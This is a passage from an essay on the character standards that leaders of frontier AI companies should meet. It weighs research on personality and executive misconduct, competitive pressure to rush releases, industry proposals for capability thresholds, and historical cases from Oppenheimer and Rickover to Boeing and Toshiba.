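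Personality did correlate with how the 16 helpers helped. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide whether to stop in an instant, which leaves little room for personality, but think longer about how to help. Deciding whether to release an AI model takes weeks of thought. If Darley and Batson are right, a chief executive's character should affect that decision more than a student's character affected the decision to stop in the alley, though 16 people is a very small sample.

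Doris also considers the replies of virtue ethicists, who follow Aristotle in putting good character at the centre of ethics. One reply is that virtue is rare, so we should expect most people in experiments to behave badly. Another is that virtue consists in noticing what matters morally, which people might do reliably even when they fail to act on it. Doris answers that a virtue almost nobody attains loses much of its practical appeal, and that hurry seems to have stopped some of the students from noticing that the man needed help. The first reply is particularly unhelpful to anyone choosing an AI executive, because if hardly anybody stays honest under pressure, a board with a dozen candidates will probably not find one who does.

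A better reply is that a standard for AI leaders doesn't need robust traits. Doris accepts that people can have "local" traits, his term for dispositions to behave consistently across very similar situations. A board needs to know whether a candidate reports bad news to the people who oversee her when doing so could hurt her or the company, rather than whether she is honest with everyone about everything. She may have faced that situation many times.

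Looking at many occasions instead of one also helps. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between two honesty tests was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But if single tests correlate at *r*, the average of *n* tests correlates with the average of *n* similar tests at *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For nine tests and an *r* of 0.23, this gives 0.73. So although one lie is weak evidence about a chief executive, 20 years of dealings with boards, partners and staff can be strong evidence. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, also doubts that the errors seen in psychology experiments pervade everyday judgements of people.

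Situationism still has a practical lesson for leaders. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Doris reports that when Milgram asked people how far they would go, none expected to pass 300 volts. In one standard version, 65% of the actual participants went to the maximum of 450. Doris concludes that confidence in one's own character is dangerous, and that it is wiser to avoid a tempting situation than to count on resisting it. An executive who took this seriously would give someone else the power to stop a launch, and would do so long before the launch date, when she was under less pressure.

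The philosopher Mark Alfano is more optimistic about praising people's characters, because adults who are told they are generous become more generous. That may work for ordinary kindness, but a chief executive whom admirers call uniquely responsible could conclude from the praise that she needs no supervision.

### What past conduct predicts

Researchers have tested the stability of character more directly by studying misconduct at work. In *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (2015), Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith compared the legal records of chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that American regulators had accused of accounting fraud with those at similar companies that had not been accused. The records included speeding tickets, drunk driving and domestic violence. Executives with a record were more likely to have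 committed fraud. A taste for expensive cars, boats and houses did not predict an executive's own fraud, but fraud by other insiders and unintentional accounting errors were more common under chief executives with such tastes.

This method can't measure what share of executives with a record will commit fraud, because the researchers began with known fraud cases and then found comparison companies. The share must be small, since many people get speeding tickets and few executives are ever accused of fraud. The regulators presumably also missed some frauds, and executives who avoid detection may differ from those who get caught.

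*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) measured misconduct rates using a public register of American financial advisers' settlements with customers, penalties from regulators and similar events. It followed about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The difference remained large among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, so bad firms alone don't explain it.

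About 0.6% of advisers committed misconduct in a typical year. The rate for those with a record was five times as high, which implies about 3%, still a small risk in any one year. But if these rates held steady for a decade, about 26% of advisers with a record would commit misconduct again, compared with about 6% of advisers overall who would commit any. Past conduct therefore matters more for someone who will hold a post for a long time, as founders often do.

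Infidelity also somewhat predicts misconduct at work, which is relevant to Boyd, the invented executive who hid an affair. In 2015 hackers published customer records from Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana analyzed these records in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019). They found that police officers and financial advisers who had used the site were more likely to have committed misconduct at work. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used it were more than twice as likely to have engaged in misconduct.

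This is evidence against the view that deceit in private is never related to deceit at work. But it is not a good reason to investigate executives' marriages. People who sign up to a website to arrange affairs may differ from other unfaithful people, and a low risk is usually still low when doubled. A candidate's dealings with former boards are more relevant to an AI company, which can ask about them without intruding on the candidate's family.

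None of these researchers studied frontier AI developers, whose leaders are too few for a study of this kind. The research also concerns fraud and cheating, so it would not identify someone like Cole, the honest executive who took risks with other people's safety but would have a clean record. It does support closer supervision for a leader with a proven history of deceiving colleagues or investors. A 26% chance of further misconduct could justify an outside review but not a lifetime ban, based on the earlier comparison of the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from doing nothing. Many offenders have no earlier record, so a clean record is no reason to supervise anyone less.

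Circumstances also affect how people behave, but those circumstances include other people. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham, 2018) studied financial advisers who gained new co-workers when their firms merged. An adviser was 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the new co-workers had a history of it. A chief executive shapes much of everyone else's situation at a company, because she decides whom to promote and how managers treat bad news. Situationists therefore also have a reason to care about her character.

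### When competition overrides character

Competition may keep even a leader with an excellent record from being careful. In a November 30 statement, covered the same day in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman presented OpenAI's costly September pause as an example of this problem. The company had begun the pause without knowing what its rivals were doing. They called for shared standards so that developers who take more care don't fall behind those who take less.

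The two executives proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather give up on superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, than let humans lose control of the future to it. They asked every other leading developer to promise the same.

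OpenAI's plan would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes some serious gaps in the plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The plan also doesn't specify how to enforce the limits.

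A simple game shows how competition and character interact. Suppose two companies must each choose to delay a model or rush it out. If both delay, each earns $6 billion, and if both rush, each earns $3 billion. If only one rushes, it earns $7 billion and the other earns nothing. A leader who cares only about money will always rush, because rushing earns $7 billion instead of $6 billion if the other company delays, and $3 billion instead of nothing if the other company rushes.

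Now suppose both leaders dislike endangering the public as much as losing $2 billion. If the rival delays, rushing is worth $5 billion to each leader, less than the $6 billion from delaying. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth $1 billion and delaying is still worth nothing. Each will therefore do what she expects the other to do. A leader who disliked the danger as much as losing $4 billion would delay whatever her rival did, but her company would earn nothing if the rival rushed, and her investors might replace her.

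OpenAI's account of its September pause fits the middle case best. Moderately conscientious leaders may need little more than reliable evidence that their rivals are being careful too. If one leader is ruthless, evidence won't be enough, and only a penalty of more than $3 billion for rushing would make delay the better choice in every case. Character therefore still matters when companies compete. Competition raises the standard of character that caution requires, and good rules lower it again to one an ordinary executive might meet.

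Madison's plan is also harder to apply to AI companies than it seems. The branches of government can block one another, but Google can't veto an OpenAI release. It can only try to release something better or sooner. Altman and Brockman say commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They may be right, but the same competition puts any company that slows down at a disadvantage.

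Anthropic's decision to delay its next model shows that companies have some room to be careful without a law. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular security incident forced the decision, and the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading can't show what the delay will cost, especially since Amodei announced it in an essay that also covered regulation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the lost time. Amodei himself thinks voluntary measures aren't enough and wants a law.

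Some critics think it is a mistake to seek the leaders' cooperation. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns governments against any plan that needs Altman's agreement, because he "doesn't have the power to save the world". The supplement is right that he could not stop his competitors by stopping OpenAI. But he could still do a good deal of damage by himself, even without the power to prevent a disaster.

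### Whether a strict standard drives good people away

A higher standard might change who wants the job. Conscientious people may dislike having strangers investigate their lives, or fear that one honest mistake would end their careers. People who lie well have less to fear from an interview about their ethics. If enough good candidates withdraw, the standard could leave the job to worse ones.

If six of ten candidates are honest and four are dishonest, a random choice has a 40% chance of picking a dishonest one. Suppose a new standard keeps out two of the dishonest candidates. If one honest candidate also withdraws, two of the remaining seven are dishonest, and the chance falls to 29%. If three honest candidates withdraw, it is 40% again, and if four withdraw, it rises to 50%. The standard helps only if it removes a larger share of the dishonest candidates than of the honest ones.

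This is a good argument against only some standards. Publishing every candidate's medical history would deter honest and dishonest people alike. Punishing everyone who admits a past mistake would be worse, since it would mainly hurt people who tell the truth. But a duty to give the board accurate test results adds almost no burden for an honest person, because she would have done it anyway. Severe penalties for proven deceit also fall mostly on deceivers, if the process for proving it is fair.

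There is little direct evidence about AI executives, but financial advisers offer a comparison. Egan and his colleagues found that about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. They tended to move to firms with worse records. If only one AI developer adopted a strict standard, an executive who failed it could join a less demanding company or start one. An industry-wide standard would make this much harder.

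Some entry requirements seem to improve conduct. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter (2020) studied a 2010 change that reduced the share of an American investment adviser exam devoted to rules and ethics. Advisers who had passed the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than colleagues at the same employer who had passed the newer one. An exam for junior advisers is very different from a standard for leaders of AI companies, but the result shows that testing ethics more heavily at entry doesn't necessarily leave a profession with worse people.

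### The people who run the institutions

The main reply to Freese is that the leaders of AI companies influence the institutions meant to restrain them. These leaders help design the rules, lobby over them, and supply much of the information that regulators use. An unscrupulous leader can weaken a safeguard in any of these ways.

AI company leaders are already helping to write the law. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was releasing its own legislative proposal on testing frontier models and promised substantial financial backing for its policy work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's later proposals would let regulators block training as well as commercial releases. Also in June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* said that no single company should shape AI's future and that companies should be open about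 how they try to influence policy.

Critics often assume that such proposals are self-serving. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was scaring officials into writing rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. The accusation is unproven. Sincerity is hard to establish, but it is easier to check whether a proposal would restrain the company that wrote it. A regulator with the power to stop Anthropic's training runs would restrain the company whatever Amodei's motives are.

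Companies also spend money on elections. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described safety campaigners weighing the threat from super PACs, political funds that can raise unlimited sums, in 2025. Meta had set up its own super PAC, and one called Leading the Future supported candidates friendly to the AI industry. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, doubted that such spending had decided many elections. Even so, a leader who publicly asks for regulation while paying to defeat the politicians who propose it would fail any reasonable standard of candour, and rules about model testing would not cover this conduct.

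A company's leaders can rewrite its commitments. Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission description in its latest tax filing, though every earlier filing had included it. The change may have had little practical effect, but it illustrates why a written commitment protects the public only to the extent that the company's leaders can't quietly change it.

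Freese's example of salmonella supports the reply. In 2008 and 2009 an outbreak that investigators traced to the Peanut Corporation of America made more than 700 people ill and was linked to nine deaths. The United States had food safety laws and inspectors, and a private auditor had rated the company's plant in Georgia "superior". Yet the company had shipped products with false certificates stating that they were free of salmonella. A jury convicted its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. The institutions had relied on his company's documents, and they punished him only after people had died.

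### Rivals or complements

Madison thought government needed good people as well as good institutions. In *The Federalist 57* he argued that a constitution should first obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. At Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, he called it "a chimerical idea" that any form of government could secure liberty without virtue in the people. He relied more on voters' ability to choose well than on the virtue of those they chose. The public doesn't choose the heads of AI companies, so the duty to choose well falls on boards and owners.

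Rules can sometimes weaken people's better motives. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Parents seem to have started to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. A small fine for skipping a safety test might have the same effect on an AI company. A rule that forbids release without the test is less likely to, because the company can't pay to skip it.

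Rules may also work better on some people than on others. In a later study of insider trading, Davidson, Dey and Smith found that strong corporate governance appeared to restrain executives whose only recorded offences were traffic violations, but was much less effective with those who had committed serious offences. If this holds more widely, choosing leaders well makes rules more effective, but a correlation among executives who trade shares is only limited evidence of that.

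American regulators relied on both rules and the people who would apply them when they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements. The most important, in its view, obliges directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security matters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreements also gave a key role to oversight by Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

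Scrutiny of leaders' character and work on rules compete for legislators' limited time. A year of hearings about whether one founder is a liar could take the place of a law that binds all founders, but it need not, because doubts about a person can also help the case for rules. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites reporting that questions Altman's honesty, a subject on which Altman's critics and defenders disagree. Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman deciding alone to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack, and even readers who trust Altman completely should answer no.

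Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* likewise prefers legal duties to the judgement of individual companies, and points out that carmakers fitted seat belts because liability, insurers and legislators pushed them to. A rule requiring seat belts depends little on anyone's honesty, because an inspector can check the car. Where regulators can run a test themselves, they should rely on it and worry less about the chief executive's honesty. Her honesty matters most where regulators can't run a test, such as when a company has a dangerous model it has not yet disclosed.

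## How earlier technology leaders were judged

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. No inspector could test whether he would keep nuclear secrets, so in 1954 US officials judged his character. The comparison with AI comes partly from the industry itself. Andrew Marantz, who profiled Altman for the *New Yorker* with Ronan Farrow, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they compare him with Oppenheimer because Altman makes the comparison himself. In 2015, for instance, Altman wrote to Musk that AI needed a Manhattan Project.

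### Oppenheimer's security hearing

By 1953 Oppenheimer was a part-time consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear weapons programme. Lewis Strauss became the commission's chairman that July. Four days later he took steps to open a new investigation of Oppenheimer, according to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954). In December the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and gave him a list of charges. Some concerned his past friendships with Communists, and others his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which Strauss had championed in 1949.

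A board of three, led by the university president Gordon Gray, heard about 40 witnesses in April and May 1954. All three members agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, according to Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, a newspaper report from that June. But Gray and the industrialist Thomas Morgan recommended against restoring his clearance, while the chemist Ward Evans dissented. Gray and Morgan found that Oppenheimer had seriously disregarded security rules, was open to influence, had behaved in a "disturbing" way in the hydrogen bomb programme, and had been less than candid with the board.

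The commission made the final decision on June 29, voting 4 to 1 against Oppenheimer. The majority found "fundamental defects" in his character (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). It explicitly applied a higher standard, reasoning that his positions of high trust had brought "a commensurately high obligation of unequivocal character and conduct". It listed six false or contradictory statements. The worst dated from 1943, when Oppenheimer told a military intelligence officer about a Soviet attempt to obtain information from him. He had waited eight months to report it, and he invented much of the story to protect his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had made the approach. He then refused for almost four months to name Chevalier, and later admitted under oath that the story was false.

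Thomas Murray voted with the majority but was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules and held that "where responsibility is highest, fidelity should be most perfect". He thought it was no defence that Oppenheimer had revealed nothing to his Communist friends, because the rules restricted the friendships themselves.

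Henry Smyth, a physicist, cast the dissenting vote. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, argued that a person's character mattered only as far as it affected the chance that he would reveal secrets. Government agents had watched Oppenheimer for much of the previous 11 years, reading his mail and checking his telephone calls, and nothing in the record suggested that he had ever revealed a secret. Smyth called the Chevalier lie inexcusable, but it was old, and Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since. Smyth found the other evidence weak, and two of the six examples depended on a garbled transcript.

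Smyth better explained the purpose of a character test, which is to predict how someone will behave in the post. Eleven years of surveillance is much stronger evidence of whether someone keeps secrets than their choice of friends is. But the majority was right to treat the 1943 lie as serious, because investigators depend on truthful answers. That lie mattered whether or not it caused harm, as did the lie that Ames, the invented executive, told about a safety review.

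### How a policy dispute became a question of character

The most troubling part of the case is how Gray and Morgan judged Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. They thought the project would have gone ahead more vigorously with his enthusiastic support. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, they concluded that his opposition had affected the country's security "whatever the motivation". Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later weigh his enthusiasm. A statement printed in Physics Today in July 1954 warned that advisers might start giving advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

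The commission dropped this ground and said that neither it nor Gray's board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the board's findings. Gray and Morgan wrote of his "conduct" rather than his opinions, but that conduct was largely arguing against the bomb and then failing to show enthusiasm for it. Another 1954 essay, also called *The Oppenheimer Case*, estimated that the policy dispute filled about two-thirds of the transcript.

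One of the commission's six examples also involved this dispute. In October 1949 Oppenheimer reported that his advisory committee opposed a crash programme to build the bomb. He did not mention a letter from an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, who wrote that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. Smyth replied that Oppenheimer had accurately reported the view of the eight members who attended, that he had left the letter in the files he handed over, and that Seaborg raised no objection at the next meeting. People who already distrusted Oppenheimer's position on the bomb were likely to see a lack of candour in an omission that might have been an ordinary slip.

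To check whether a policy dispute has influenced a judgement of character, one can ask whether the judges would have treated an ally the same way. Oppenheimer had told the FBI in 1946 that his story about Chevalier was false. The commission reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance, and Strauss, then an ordinary commissioner, went along. By 1953 Eisenhower had tightened the rules, and the commission argued that the hearing had brought out new facts. But Oppenheimer had also become the best-known opponent of a weapon that Strauss, now chairman, wanted. Strauss also asked the FBI to wiretap him, which the public learned only in 1975, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*.

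The penalty was also too severe for the strength of the proof. Gray's board resolved "any doubts whatsoever" in favour of national security, as Time reported. Under the earlier comparison of *F* and *M*, such a low standard of proof suits a step that would do little harm to an innocent person. One such step was to let Oppenheimer's contract expire on June 30, the day after the commission voted. Strauss declined to do this, according to The New York Review of Books, though Oppenheimer also chose a hearing to clear his name. The commission instead published a finding of defective character that ended his career in government.

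Nobody has shown that removing Oppenheimer made any secrets safer. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She concluded that the commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had wanted to discredit him in the debate over nuclear policy. Her order dealt with the process and did not reconsider whether he had been a security risk.

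Murray voted against Oppenheimer, but he offered the best protection against this kind of mistake. He thought a government could judge what people did or failed to do, but not their beliefs or enthusiasm, and he warned against creating a "crime of opinion". On this view, a board could not treat a safety chief as untrustworthy because she had argued against a profitable launch, just as it could not dismiss Dunn, the invented executive, for his opinions about humanity's future.

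The US government's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 raises a similar concern. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. WNYC Studios reports that the Defense Department then called the company a national security risk, and that Anthropic sued. The label applied to a company rather than a person, but it also followed a policy disagreement.

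### Rickover and the nuclear navy

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He interviewed applicants himself, often harshly, before letting them work with reactors, whereas the commission had judged Oppenheimer years after the conduct in question. Jimmy Carter, the future president, told him proudly that he had finished 59th in a class of 820 at the Naval Academy. Rickover asked whether he had done his best, and Carter admitted that he hadn't always. Rickover asked "Why not?" and ended the interview, but he still accepted Carter.

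Rickover also insisted on individual responsibility. In 1961 he told Congress that responsibility could rest only in a single individual, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*. He argued that sharing or delegating it did not reduce a person's own portion. He applied this to daily work, so when a valve failed, a named person had to explain why. Thompson later rejected the excuse of "many hands" on similar grounds.

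The programme's safety record is very good. By December 2024 its ships had travelled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power, and its reactors had run for a combined total of more than 7,600 years, according to the Department of Energy (2025). The government's nuclear security agency, NNSA, claimed in a statement archived in 2009 that the programme had never had a reactor accident. In *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the reactor design they examined met civilian safety requirements, but that minor accidents had occurred and that the programme had previously been exempt from outside oversight.

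Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. If reactor accidents occurred independently at an average rate of one every 2,500 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 7,600 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident roughly every 26 years. But the Soviet navy's experience suggests that the American record was not simply luck. A reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant in 1961, and eight crew members died of radiation within weeks. Another Soviet submarine reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985, killing ten people.

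Nobody can measure how much of the difference came from Rickover's interviews. He also controlled the training, the designs and the suppliers, and the officers he rejected never ran a reactor, so they can't be compared with those he accepted. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) credits his philosophy of technical excellence and personal accountability, but the society is an organisation of nuclear professionals and has reason to admire him.

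The loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963 is evidence that procedures matter. It sank with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed and the reactor shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to reach the surface. The Navy doesn't count this as a reactor accident. It responded with a programme called SUBSAFE, which requires documented checks on every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it surface. The Navy has lost only one submarine at sea since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed the programme.

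Francis Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* describes Rickover's leadership as successful but extremely demeaning to subordinates, and says he was deferential towards Congress, the real source of his power. His career supports the earlier conclusion that AI leaders need honesty and prudence more than warmth. But a leader who humiliates people may frighten them into hiding bad news. Rickover reduced this risk by requiring frequent reports from people throughout the programme, so no single subordinate could easily keep a problem from him.

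Rickover failed by his own standard in one respect. Between 1961 and 1977 he accepted more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built many of his submarines. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* reports that he demanded some of the gifts, and that they included diamond earrings, a jade pendant and $1,871 in cleaning bills for his suits. General Dynamics also bought two water buffalo horns to satisfy his request for fruit knives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knives Made from Buffalo Horns Went to Rickover* (1985).

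After a board of three senior Navy officials investigated the gifts, Navy Secretary John Lehman censured Rickover by letter in May 1985, more than three years after Rickover had retired. Lehman called the censure the "maximum punitive action" available, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rickover Censure Follows Long, Stormy Career* (1985). He also fined General Dynamics $676,283, ten times the value of the gifts. By August the company was in line for more than $642 million in new Navy contracts, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported, so the fine was about 0.1% of their value.

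Rickover maintained that no gift had ever affected his decisions. He may have been right, since he had publicly accused General Dynamics, which gave him gifts, of trying to cheat the government. This wouldn't excuse him under Thompson's appearance standard, because outsiders had no way to know whether the gifts had influenced him. The case also fits Doris's idea of local traits. Rickover's three decades of strictness about reactors were poor evidence of how he would handle gifts, which he was careless about for at least 16 years.

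### The scientists' pause at Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted other scientists, found that he couldn't rule out a danger, and put off the experiment.

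Other laboratories soon learned to splice DNA more easily. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. The first would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would have spliced DNA from animal viruses into DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

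Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to resume most of their work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, while a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded.

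The pause lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists to stop only the experiments they named, and they planned a meeting to decide when to resume. Few laboratories could do this work, and the people who ran them knew one another and depended on the same public funders. The scientists who asked for the pause had also stopped their own experiments, which made it harder to suspect them of trying to hold back rivals.

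Most of them also had little money at stake. In the earlier game between two companies, a company that delayed alone earned nothing, whereas a biologist who waited until February risked only being second to a discovery. Commercial interest was growing, and Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, but Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. In *Asilomar 1975* (2008), Berg concluded that scientists at public institutions must act early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. By that reasoning, it became too late for frontier AI some years ago, when corporate scientists came to dominate the field.

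The scientists at Asilomar mainly judged experiments, not one another. Serious action against an individual came later, after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients genetically altered cells in 1980 without the approvals he needed. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division. Public funding made this kind of enforcement possible, so it is harder to use against a company that pays for its own research.

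It is uncertain whether the pause made anyone safer. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments it covered, but later research suggested that most of them were much less dangerous than people had feared. The government began to relax its rules within a few years. The pause was still reasonable given what scientists knew in 1974. Under Hand's formula, even a small chance of a new epidemic justifies a precaution that delays research by only a few months.

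Asilomar was a weaker answer to the argument from consent. The people who wanted to do the experiments also decided how safe the experiments had to be, and they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, members of the public proved able to judge the risk without simply forbidding the research. The city council temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and appointed a panel of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists and then recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions.

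### Boeing, Facebook and Toshiba

Dennis Muilenburg was chief executive of Boeing when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. When a congressional committee asked him about resigning, he defended staying on by testifying that the accidents had happened on his watch and that he felt responsible for seeing the problem through.

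Boeing's directors removed Dennis Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019 and dismissed him as chief executive that December. They said the company needed to restore confidence and repair relations with regulators and customers. They did not publicly find that he had caused the two 737 MAX crashes or lied about them. He left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits but no severance. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's allegation that he had misled investors about the plane's safety, without admitting or denying it.

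Dismissing Muilenburg did not by itself make Boeing's planes safer. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and airlines had retrained their pilots. Boeing's directors replaced Muilenburg with David Calhoun, who had sat on the board since 2009. In January 2024, while Calhoun was still in charge, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Federal investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight by Boeing. Calhoun may have improved other things, but the company still had serious weaknesses.

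Mark Zuckerberg publicly accepted responsibility and kept his job. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, disclosed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users. "I started Facebook, I run it, and I'm responsible for what happens here," Zuckerberg told Congress that April. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes from outside investors supported a proposal for an independent chairman, but it failed because Zuckerberg controlled about 60% of all stockholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

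In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices. The settlement required Mark Zuckerberg to certify that the company was complying, but it imposed no personal liability on him. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly for that reason. Whether users' privacy improved is disputed. In 2023 the commission alleged that the company, by then renamed Meta, had not fully complied with the settlement, which Meta denied.

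Zuckerberg's admission was probably sincere, but it had few consequences for him. Walzer's complaint about the suffering servant, who decides his own punishment, applies here. An executive's acceptance of responsibility is useful to the public only if somebody else can then decide the consequences, and nobody else at a founder-controlled company can.

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. In 1987 the US Senate voted to block Toshiba's sales in the United States for at least two years, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours, according to Observer. Toshiba maintained that neither man had known about the sales, but they did not offer ignorance as an excuse. They resigned because the wrongdoing had occurred in a company they were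 supposed to control.

The Japanese government tightened its export laws that year, and Toshiba introduced stricter checks on what it sold abroad. These changes probably did more than the resignations to prevent another illegal sale. The resignations may have protected the company, since the sanctions Congress passed in 1988 were much milder for Toshiba itself than the Senate's first version. A company can therefore use a leader's departure to reduce its own punishment. A rule that leaders must resign after any serious failure would give them a strong reason to hide failures, so it would work badly unless someone else could discover them.

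### Where the comparisons fail

| Case | Standard | Who judged, and on what evidence | Penalty | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, 1954 | Exemplary candour and obedience to security rules | A three-member board, then five commissioners, using testimony and surveillance files | Loss of clearance | No sign that secrets became safer |
| Rickover, 1985 | No gifts from contractors | Three Navy officials, using evidence of the gifts | Letter of censure after retirement | No known effect on reactors |
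| Berg and Asilomar, 1974–75 | Postpone experiments of unknown risk | The scientists themselves, using expert opinion | None during the pause | No known outbreak, but probably little danger |
| Muilenburg, 2019 | Keep the confidence of regulators and customers | Boeing's board, after two crashes | Dismissal, then a $1 million settlement | Software improved, but other faults remained |
| Zuckerberg, 2018–19 | Protect users' data | Congress, stockholders and a regulator, using the company's record | None personally, but a $5 billion penalty for the company | Disputed |
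| Toshiba, 1987 | Answer for a subsidiary, whatever the leaders knew | The US Senate and the leaders themselves, after illegal sales | Two resignations | Tighter export checks |

Oppenheimer and Rickover worked on government projects, where the state owned the technology and decided who could use it. The commission shut Oppenheimer out of nuclear weapons work throughout the country with a single decision. No American agency has comparable power over the chief executive of an AI company. But state control would not guarantee a fair judge. Strauss headed the commission that ruled on Oppenheimer and had opposed him in the dispute over the bomb.

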